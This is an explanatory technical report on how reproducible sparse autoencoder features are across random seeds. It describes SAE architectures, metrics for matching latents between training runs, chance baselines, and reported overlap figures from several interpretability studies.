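# Reproducibility of sparse autoencoder features across random seeds and training runs

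## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. It learns a large set of directions and rebuilds the activity for each input as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features, and people can often name what one stands for, such as Arabic script or legal citations. Features are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network works by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. Training starts from random numbers, and two SAEs trained on the same data with different starting numbers learn features that only partly match. The reported overlap varies greatly between studies, and researchers disagree about whether the mismatch is a defect of the method or a fact about the networks.

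### Neurons and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the activation has 768 entries in the residual stream, the channel that carries information from one layer to the next. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block whose activation lists the output of each neuron.

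Reading the list one neuron at a time sometimes works, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own one-layer language model, the researchers found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

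The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each concept as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, since one concept's presence looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. The interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network kept the two most important at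 right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it represented more of them, with some interference.

The case against neurons looks weaker in 2026 than it did then. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) attributed Inception v1's messy neurons to weak tools and fixable faults in its architecture. It also estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A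 neuron can pass that test and still fire on unrelated inputs at different times, so the result does not rule out superposition. But the expectation that SAE runs should agree grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which is now in dispute.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations really are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this in two steps. Let x be an activation, a list of n numbers, and let m be the number of units in the SAE, usually several times n. The encoder computes

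f = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix with m rows, one for each unit, and the product Ex measures how far x points along each row. The list b holds m offsets, or biases. The activation function σ allows no negative values and sets most entries to zero. The result f is a list of m numbers that give the strength with which each unit fires. The decoder then computes

x̂ = Df + c

where D is a matrix with m columns d₁, …, dₘ, each a direction in the space of activations, and c is a constant offset of n numbers. Written out, the reconstruction x̂ is c + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ, a sum in which only the few units with nonzero f take part. The columns of D together form the dictionary, and m is its size or width. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small:

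L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows as the units become more active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its row of E and its column of D. Many papers call it a feature, but that word can also mean a variable that the network itself is supposed to represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses separate terms to avoid this confusion. The distinction matters throughout this report because the question is whether latents correspond to the network's own variables.

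As a small example, suppose n = 2 and m = 3. Let the decoder directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and let the rows of E be the same three directions. Let every entry of b be −0.1, let c be zero, and let σ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the activation x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 for the first latent and 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 for the second. For the third it computes −1.8 − 3.2 − 0.1 = −5.1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. So f = (2.9, 3.9, 0), and the decoder returns 2.9 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1) = (2.9, 3.9). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If S(f) is the sum of the entries of f, here 6.8, and λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.02 + 0.068 = 0.088. Real cases are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

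SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE keeps every positive value and uses the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm) as its penalty, which has the side effect of shrinking the values it keeps.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, with no need for a penalty; with k = 1, the toy case would return (0, 3.9).
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so that some inputs can use more than k latents and others fewer, and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards.
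- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.
- A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, which counters the shrinkage.

ReLU SAEs also need a rule that stops training from lowering the L1 penalty without making activations sparser. Doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving its latent's activation lowers the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and training could continue this rescaling indefinitely. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1.

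### What a seed changes

Before training begins, a program fills the SAE's matrices with values from a random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed always produces the same values. To isolate the seed's effect, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They trained each SAE, with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the first 8 billion tokens of that model's own training text. They kept the data, its order and the hyperparameters (settings such as width and k that a researcher chooses in advance) the same for every SAE. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, define the comparison a little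 more loosely, fixing the dataset, architecture and hyperparameters and letting the randomness of training vary.

Starting weights can matter because the loss is not convex. It has many local minima, and the one that training reaches can depend on where it starts. SAEs trained from the same seed can therefore learn similar features because they share starting weights. For example, Balagansky and colleagues matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the positive result probably depends on that shared seed.

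Latents have no natural order, so comparing two runs takes more than laying their matrices side by side. Swapping the first two latents in the toy case means swapping two rows of E, two entries of b and two columns of D. The encoder then returns (3.9, 2.9, 0), the decoder adds the same two arrows in the other order, and the reconstruction is still (2.9, 3.9). Three latents have six possible orderings. For 32,768 latents, the number of orderings has more than 130,000 digits. Every ordering gives an SAE that computes the same function with the same features, so a latent's position carries no information. For example, in one pair of runs that Paulo and Belrose compared, latent 1817 of one SAE and latent 66 of the other both fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often", and their directions nearly coincide.

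Song and colleagues formalize this by defining two dictionaries D and D′ as equivalent if D′ = DPΛ, where P is a matrix that only reorders columns and Λ is a diagonal matrix that only rescales them or flips their sign. To test for exact or approximate equivalence, a researcher must first pair the latents of the two runs by similarity and then measure how closely the pairs match.

### Why researchers expected agreement

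If a network stores a definite list of variables as directions, and an SAE recovers them, then a second SAE with a different seed should recover them too, because the network has not changed. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that the method would return if the dictionary had no size limit, and that smaller dictionaries return a coarser version of it.

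Bricken and colleagues also tested a harder case than a change of SAE seed. They trained two one-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from different seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and matched every feature in the first SAE to the most similar feature in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. They took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model, but noted that the agreement could also come from the dictionary learning process itself, if it influences the features in a consistent way. They stayed agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

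Others wanted features that not only recur but can also be listed in full. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope, from Elhage and colleagues, to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". A full list would help safety work, because a claim that a model will never lie covers everything the model might do, and nobody can check such a claim against an incomplete list. To make the goal precise, Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Disagreement between seeds bears most directly on uniqueness, but it also bears on completeness, because if a second run produces readable features that the first one lacks, the first list was not complete.

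In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs to reconstruct activations from the residual stream of GPT-2 small and found that two seeds gave similar features. They also trained SAEs end to end, which requires only that the network's final predictions stay the same when the SAE's output replaces the activation. Those SAEs learned quite different features from one seed to the next. When the training also required matching the network's activations at later layers, the features were again similar across seeds. Many different feature sets can evidently produce the same predictions, so how well two runs agree depends partly on how tightly the training objective constrains the features.

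Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size and found that 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way). Their paper nevertheless argues against canonical units, because SAEs of different sizes decompose the activations differently. The 94 percent figure is also somewhat generous, since several latents can be matched to the same counterpart.

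Paulo and Belrose cite both studies for an overlap above 90 percent, but report only 30 percent for their own largest SAE, on the language model Llama 3 8B. They point out that the GPT-2 SAEs were smaller than theirs and used ReLU instead of TopK. The size difference is not clear-cut, however. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia runs, but only about 26,000 were still firing in the layer-6 ReLU SAE they examined most closely.

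One of two possible explanations for the disagreement is that it is an artifact of the method. On this view, the network has one set of variables, but training runs settle into different local optima of the loss and miss different parts of that set. Paulo and Belrose do attribute the mismatch, mathematically, to the many local optima of the loss, although they had expected those optima to share more features. Song and colleagues argue that suitable architecture and training can bring runs into close agreement. If they are right, and if the dictionary the runs converge on also matches the network's own variables, the low agreement figures are due to immature tools.

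The other possibility is that the representation itself can be decomposed in several ways. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that learn to solve physical equations, interprets low agreement between seeds as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions of the same latent space". *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes one way this could happen. In synthetic data, where the true features are known, some features filled a small subspace instead of a single direction. The SAEs recovered the subspace, but their individual latents did not line up with the features, much as the same plane can be described by many pairs of axes. For example, the toy activation (3, 4) is 3 along one axis plus 4 along the other, but it is also 5 along the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Other activations might show which description is right, for instance if the two axes usually appeared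 separately. If they do not, nothing in the activations favours one dictionary over the other, so even if better training made the runs agree, their agreement would not reflect the data.

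## How can two runs be compared?

Studies pair latents and score the pairs in different ways, so two percentages that look comparable may measure different things.

Most measures start from the decoder directions. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the decoder directions of run A and b₁, …, bₘ those of run B, all scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of aᵢ and bⱼ is then their dot product, aᵢ · bⱼ.

### Pairing the latents

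The simplest rule gives each latent in run A its nearest neighbour in run B, meaning the latent with the highest cosine. The average of these cosines is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)

Under this rule several latents in A can have the same neighbour in B. One-to-one matching forbids that. It uses every latent in B exactly once and picks the assignment π with the highest total similarity:

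π = the permutation that maximises Σᵢ aᵢ · b_π(i)

The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every ordering, but its running time grows with the cube of m. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to run it on dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

A small example in the plane shows how the rules can differ. Suppose run A has learned directions at 0, 40 and 90 degrees, and run B has learned directions at 5, 60 and 140 degrees. The cosines are:

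| | B at 5° | B at 60° | B at 140° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0° | 0.996 | 0.500 | −0.766 |
| A at 40° | 0.819 | 0.940 | −0.174 |
| A at 90° | 0.087 | 0.866 | 0.643 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest number in each row: 0.996, 0.940 and 0.866. All three exceed 0.7, and their mean is 0.93. But this method uses B's 60-degree direction twice and omits its 140-degree direction. One-to-one matching has to pair A's 90-degree direction with B's 140-degree one, at 0.643, so only two of the three pairs exceed 0.7 and the mean falls to 0.86.

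Both results are correct. Nearest-neighbour matching tests whether run B has anything like a given latent from run A, while one-to-one matching tests whether the two dictionaries are the same. The nearest-neighbour score also depends on which run comes first. Starting from B, the 140-degree direction has no good neighbour, and the result is again two of three with a mean of 0.86. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, average the scores obtained starting from each run, which would give 0.90 here.

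On real SAEs, it has made little difference whether latents are matched to their nearest neighbours or one-to-one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tried both methods, and the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the fraction of shared latents hardly changed. When a latent did have a closer neighbour than its one-to-one partner, that neighbour was already matched to another latent.

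This holds for the SAEs tested so far, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two perpendicular directions in B can both match the same direction in A. In a dictionary with many near-duplicates, the two rules could give different results, as they do in the plane.

### Scoring the pairs

Paulo and Belrose count shared latents, and their rule uses the encoder as well as the decoder. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. Latent i of run A is shared if both matchings give it the same partner j in run B and both cosines reach 0.7:

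π_enc(i) = π_dec(i) = j, with cos(encoder i, encoder j) ≥ 0.7 and cos(decoder i, decoder j) ≥ 0.7

The remaining latents are called orphans. Each latent's encoder and decoder start out pointing in the same direction but can diverge during training, so requiring both to match is the cautious choice. The fraction of latents that meet this requirement estimates how many a second run would reproduce in both the pattern the encoder detects and the direction the decoder writes.

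PW-MCC, the measure that Song and colleagues propose, has no cutoff. It is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching of decoder directions:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) max over π of Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

PW-MCC measures how close two dictionaries are overall. It equals 1 only if the dictionaries are identical up to the order, scaling and sign of their features. With more than two runs, it is averaged over all pairs.

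The absolute value can be misleading because latents never fire negatively, so one that points the opposite way has a different function. In the plane example, taking absolute values changes the cosine between A's 0-degree and B's 140-degree directions from −0.77 to 0.77. All three pairs in one assignment then exceed 0.7 (0.766, 0.819 and 0.866), but their total of 2.45 is below the original pairing's 2.58. The algorithm therefore keeps the original pairing, and PW-MCC stays at 0.86. The example also shows that the matching with the highest total need not have the most pairs above a cutoff.

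To test whether PW-MCC tracks recovery of the true features, Song and colleagues generated synthetic data from a known dictionary and computed the same score between each SAE and that dictionary. When the SAE had as many latents as there were true features, the two scores rose and fell together during training and ended at similar values. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs matched the true dictionary at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because several latents could match one feature well and different runs settled on different ones. A low PW-MCC therefore doesn't rule out good recovery. Song and colleagues also warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still give unfaithful explanations of the network.

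Both of these scores describe a whole dictionary. The reappearance probability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a single latent. The researchers train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in seed, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other N contain a close neighbour for each anchor latent:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs k in which maxⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ 0.7) / N

Their main experiment used 96 SAEs, so N = 95. They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, meaning it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, meaning it reappears in at most 4. The average of p̂ over all anchor latents is the average nearest-neighbour share between the anchor and the other runs. The individual values distinguish cases that a comparison of two runs cannot. A share of 50 percent could mean that half the latents always return and half never do,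 or that every latent returns half the time.

A precise p̂ requires many training runs. With two SAEs, p̂ can only be 0 or 1. With 95 comparisons, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing every pair among a few runs is a poor substitute for more runs, because the pairs share SAEs. *PhysSAE*, for example, compares three SAEs per network, which gives three pairs. Each SAE belongs to two of them, so one unusual run would lower two of the three scores.

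### Why 0.80 and 42 percent are different quantities

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, while Paulo and Belrose report that 42 percent of latents were shared between two of their Pythia runs. These figures can't be compared, because the first is an average cosine and the second is a proportion of latents, and neither can be converted into the other.

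If the average cosine is 0.80, anywhere from about 33 to 100 percent of pairs could pass a cutoff of 0.7. All of them pass if every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.80, but only a third pass if a third of the pairs are identical and the rest fall just short of 0.7. Conversely, if 42 percent of pairs pass, the average could be as high as 0.83. If we consider only decoder cosines, the two headline numbers could therefore come from the same pair of runs.

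The difference in metrics probably does not explain the whole gap between the two studies. Paulo and Belrose found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 among latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and 0.33 among the others. Their average over all latents must be between these values, which puts it below the other study's 0.80. The studies therefore did get different results, but comparing 0.80 with 42 percent exaggerates the gap.

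The two kinds of score can rank runs differently. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a very small SAE, with 15 latents, on the language model ORZ-7B. Seeds 1 and 2 had 12 of 15 pairs above 0.7 and a mean cosine of 0.850. Seeds 1 and 3 had more pairs above the cutoff, 14 of 15, but a lower mean, 0.834.

Adding the encoder conditions can change the figure far more. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of latents had a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7 percent were shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. The mean maximum cosine was 0.478. Depending on which figure they saw, a reader could conclude that the runs half agreed or hardly agreed at all.

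Another comparison gives an equally wide spread. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The average matched decoder cosine was 0.454. For 66.6 percent of latents, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same counterpart, but only 2.2 percent also had both cosines above 0.7.

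The 66.6 percent is weak evidence that the runs learned the same features, since a latent's best available match may still be a poor one. In one of the researchers' examples, both matchings paired a latent for medical topics, particularly cancer, with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Two of their three example pairs also have the same index in both runs (2782 and 1507). That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, and shared starting weights can produce agreement by themselves.

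### Cutoffs and dead latents

The usual cosine cutoff of 0.7 is a convention. Its square is 0.49, so for two directions that just meet it, only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other. The choice of cutoff matters less when few pairs lie near it. Paulo and Belrose found that matched cosines formed two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated latents, so counting shared latents is reasonable.

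*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* varied the cutoff for several SAE designs on GPT-2. A higher cutoff lowered the stable fraction and raised the unstable fraction for every design, but the order of the designs stayed the same. A comparison between designs at one cutoff may therefore hold at another, even though the percentages change.

Percentages from studies with different cutoffs should not be compared directly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that at least 98 percent of features match between differently seeded networks, but its cosine cutoff of 0.5 allows matched features to be up to 60 degrees apart. When tested on the same networks, predictions about one network's components did not carry over to the other. A simple remedy is to report several numbers. *PhysSAE* gives the mean and median cosine of matched features, along with the fractions above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

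The fraction of latents that two runs share depends on whether dead latents are counted in the total. A latent is dead if it never fires, or if its weights have shrunk to nothing during training. It stays in the dictionary, but training no longer gives its direction a meaning, so there is little reason to expect it to match a latent in another run. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST settings, the shared fraction was 12.5 percent of all latents and 22.5 percent of live latents.

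Removing dead latents can lower the score rather than raise it. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. In another setting, this filter lowered the shared fraction from 3.2 to 0.6 percent, so it must have removed many latents that matched across seeds.

The choice of denominator matters most when few latents are alive. In one of their language-model SAEs, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were alive. Even if a second run had reproduced every live latent, the shared fraction of the full dictionary would have been only about 10 percent. A shared fraction is hard to interpret unless the study reports the number of live latents and the test used to identify them.

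### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two random dictionaries get a nearest-neighbour score above zero because the score uses the best of m candidates for each feature. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The highest of many such cosines is well above the typical one.

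A rough calculation gives its size. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t standard deviations falls off approximately as e^(−t²/2). Among m candidates, the largest should therefore lie near the value of t for which m × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 ln m). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

chance level ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

For m = 32,768 and n = 768, this is √(20.8 / 768), or about 0.16. The approximation is slightly too high, and a more precise calculation gives about 0.15.

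The chance level depends strongly on the dimension n and only weakly on the dictionary size m. Doubling m to 65,536 raises the estimate from 0.165 to 0.170, whereas cutting n to 128 raises it to 0.40. The same raw score can therefore be well above chance for one network and no better than chance for another.

Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposes calibrating scores against a random baseline, the maximum cosine similarity expected from the statistics of random unit vectors. Liu's predicted baselines are within 0.03 percent of measured ones for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. For TopK SAEs trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 113, the mean maximum cosine similarity eventually reached 0.73. Liu reports this as 2.44 times the random level, which implies a random level of about 0.30.

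*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* extends the idea to every stability score by computing a separate random baseline for each. The baseline can reveal failures that don't show up in the reconstruction error. In runs with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5 percent of the random level. Without the baseline, that similarity could have been mistaken for weak agreement because it was above zero.

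A drawback of multiples of chance is that their maximum depends on the baseline. Identical dictionaries score 3.3 times chance when chance is 0.30 and 6.7 times when it is 0.15. Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times random for SAEs on Pythia-410M, which has 1,024-dimensional activations, but this does not by itself show that those runs agreed more than the ones that scored 2.44. Another option is to compute the fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that a score covers. For the arithmetic transformer this is (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.61.

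A cutoff of 0.7 needs less correction for chance matches in high dimensions. At n = 768 it lies about 19 standard deviations from zero, so random dictionaries would produce practically no matches. In the plane, however, a random direction has about a 25 percent chance of lying within 46 degrees of a given one, so with three random candidates, about 58 percent of directions would have a match. The example with angles shows how matches are calculated, but its two or three matches out of three would be poor evidence of shared structure.

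Beating the random baseline is a minimum requirement. The baseline assumes that directions spread evenly over all n dimensions, but activations often vary mostly within a smaller subspace. If two dictionaries had random directions within the same 100-dimensional subspace, their chance similarity would be about 0.4, well above the baseline for 768 dimensions. Training SAEs on a network with random weights is a stricter control.

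Some procedures can also raise a score temporarily. Liu tested dead-neuron resampling, which gives unused latents new weights during training. The mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell below the level of runs without resampling. Liu attributes the jump to training dynamics rather than learned structure. Comparing the score with that of random dictionaries would not have revealed this problem, because 0.888 is nearly three times the chance level.

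### Similar directions that fire on different inputs

Neither MMCS nor PW-MCC uses the encoder, so both can be high even if the matched latents fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives an extreme example with SAEs trained on vision networks. Li copied each SAE, left the decoder directions in place, and moved the encoder rows and biases to other latents. Every latent in the copy had a partner in the original with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but it now fired on inputs that had previously activated a different latent. Li then removed the two latents in each pair one at a time, and none of the 640 pairs had closely matching effects on the network's output.

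To see what else must match, consider what two latents add across a set of inputs. On input t, the first adds the vector zₜa and the second adds z′ₜb, where zₜ and z′ₜ are their activations. Li sums the squared difference between these vectors over all inputs and divides by the squared size of the first latent's contributions. Because a and b have length 1, the result simplifies to

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

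Here c is the decoder cosine, and ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations. ρ is 1 if the latents fire on the same inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they never fire together. The ratio r is the overall strength of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. An error of 0 means that the two latents make identical contributions. The error is 1 if the second latent never fires.

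If two latents have identical directions and equal strength but their activations have a cosine of only 0.5, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for a latent with no partner. If the decoder cosine c and the activation cosine ρ are both 0.9, the error at equal strength is still 0.38. Li accepts an error of at most 0.25. The best choice of the relative strength r gives an error of 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire on the same inputs.

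Requiring the encoder directions to match helps, but it does not guarantee that two latents behave the same way. At one layer of the vision network DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed Li's test on the network's output. Biases can differ between runs, and in a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on which other latents that run has learned.

The direct way to compare two SAEs is to run both on the same inputs and compare their activations. One way is to correlate the activations of a latent from each SAE, as Bricken and colleagues did. This also works for two separately trained networks, whose directions have no common coordinates. Another is to ignore activation strength and compare only when the latents fire. If each latent fires on 1,000 tokens and they share 600 of them, their overlap is 600 of the 1,400 tokens on which either fires,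 or 0.43. These measures require more data than comparing weights, especially for rare latents, because a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens provides only about ten examples per million tokens.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports agreement between dictionaries separately from agreement between codes, where a code is the list of latent activations for an input. It scores dictionaries by absolute cosine similarity after matching, and codes by the overlap of their active latents and the distance between their activation values. It also replaces each SAE's encoder with a separate algorithm that searches for a sparse code using the learned dictionary. This replacement helps show whether the encoders are responsible when two dictionaries agree but their codes do not.

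Overlap has a blind spot, because it gives no credit for firing on similar but different tokens. Suppose one latent fires on "often" and "sometimes" in a sample of text, and another on "frequently" and "occasionally". Their overlap is zero, though they may well detect the same thing. Optimal transport, a method for measuring how far apart two distributions are, can take this similarity into account. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the network activations on which it fires most strongly, with weights proportional to the strength of firing. The distance between two latents is the lowest cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

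W = min over π of Σ π_pq × c(x_p, x_q)

In this formula, c(x_p, x_q) is the distance between two network activations and π_pq is the amount of weight moved between them. Suppose the first latent has weight 0.75 on "often" and 0.25 on "sometimes", and the second has 0.75 on "frequently" and 0.25 on "occasionally". If the distance is 0.1 from "often" to "frequently", 0.2 from "sometimes" to "occasionally", and 0.6 from "often" to "occasionally" and from "sometimes" to "frequently", the smallest total is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.125. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same number doesn't change the result, because only their proportions matter.

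Cao and colleagues used the method to match latents across layers, so they had to express both latents in a common space. SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer would not need that step, because they take the same activations as input. However, the distance does not depend on the decoder, so two latents that fire on the same inputs with the same relative strength are at distance zero even if they add entirely different directions. The method could therefore only supplement decoder cosine similarity.

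## How many features do two runs share?

In the best-known measurement, Paulo and Belrose found that their first two Pythia runs shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. They first published these figures in January 2025 and left them unchanged in the version they presented at ICLR in 2026.

Comparing two runs cannot show whether an unmatched latent would appear in a third. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, again changing only the seed, and compared all 36 pairs of the nine runs. About 35 percent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

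If every latent were equally likely to reappear in a new run, far fewer than 35 percent would be unmatched after eight runs. With a 42 percent chance of a match in each run, 58 percent of latents would be missing from one other run, 34 percent (0.58²) from two, and 1.3 percent (0.58⁸) from all eight. The 42 percent comes from a single pair of runs, but a different figure would not explain the result, because two runs would have to share only 12 percent of their latents for equal chances to leave 35 percent unmatched after eight.

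Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they return. Both numbers would follow if 35 percent of latents never reappeared and the other 65 percent each reappeared with a probability of about 0.65, which gives 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 for a single pair. The real spread is wider, because under this mixture four extra runs would cut the unmatched share to about 36 percent, whereas Paulo and Belrose saw it fall slowly as they added runs. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs they added, though nine runs are few for such a projection.

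### What larger samples of runs show

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates each latent's probability of reappearing in another run from 96 TopK SAEs, trained with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. The average probability was about 0.75. By the study's cutoffs of 95 and 5 percent, about 52 percent of latents were stable and about 10 percent were unstable. The probability must vary among latents, because if it were 0.75 for all of them, each would reappear in about 71 of the 95 other runs, give or take 4, and almost none would reach the 91 needed to count as stable.

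The remaining 38 percent of latents fall between the two cutoffs. Given the overall average of 0.75, they must reappear in roughly 60 percent of runs. The percentages are also imprecise. When the researchers compared layers and dictionary sizes, the same layer and size came out at 45 percent stable and 8 percent unstable, so a difference of a few points between two settings means little.

As a control, they trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group shrank sharply, and most latents were unstable. Most of the agreement on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on something the network learned.

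Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs with k = 64 on Pythia 70M and found that 64 percent of latents in one run had a match in both of the others. Two runs must therefore share at least 64 percent of their latents. They share at most about 80 percent, because the chance of a latent matching in both other runs is the square of its chance of matching in one.

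Song and colleagues report an average cosine (PW-MCC) of 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M rather than a count of shared latents, but their breakdown of one pair of runs sets limits on the count. Of 16,383 matched pairs, 13,640 had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83 percent can have passed 0.7. At least half must have passed 0.7 for the average to reach 0.82.

| Study | SAEs compared | Measure | Result |
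|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP, 32,768 latents | Shared latents, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP, about 131,000 latents | Shared latents, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents | Mean reappearance, decoder only | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream, 8,192 latents | Match in both other runs, decoder only | 64% |
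| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, 16,384 latents | Average matched cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, 65,536 latents | Average matched cosine | 0.79 |

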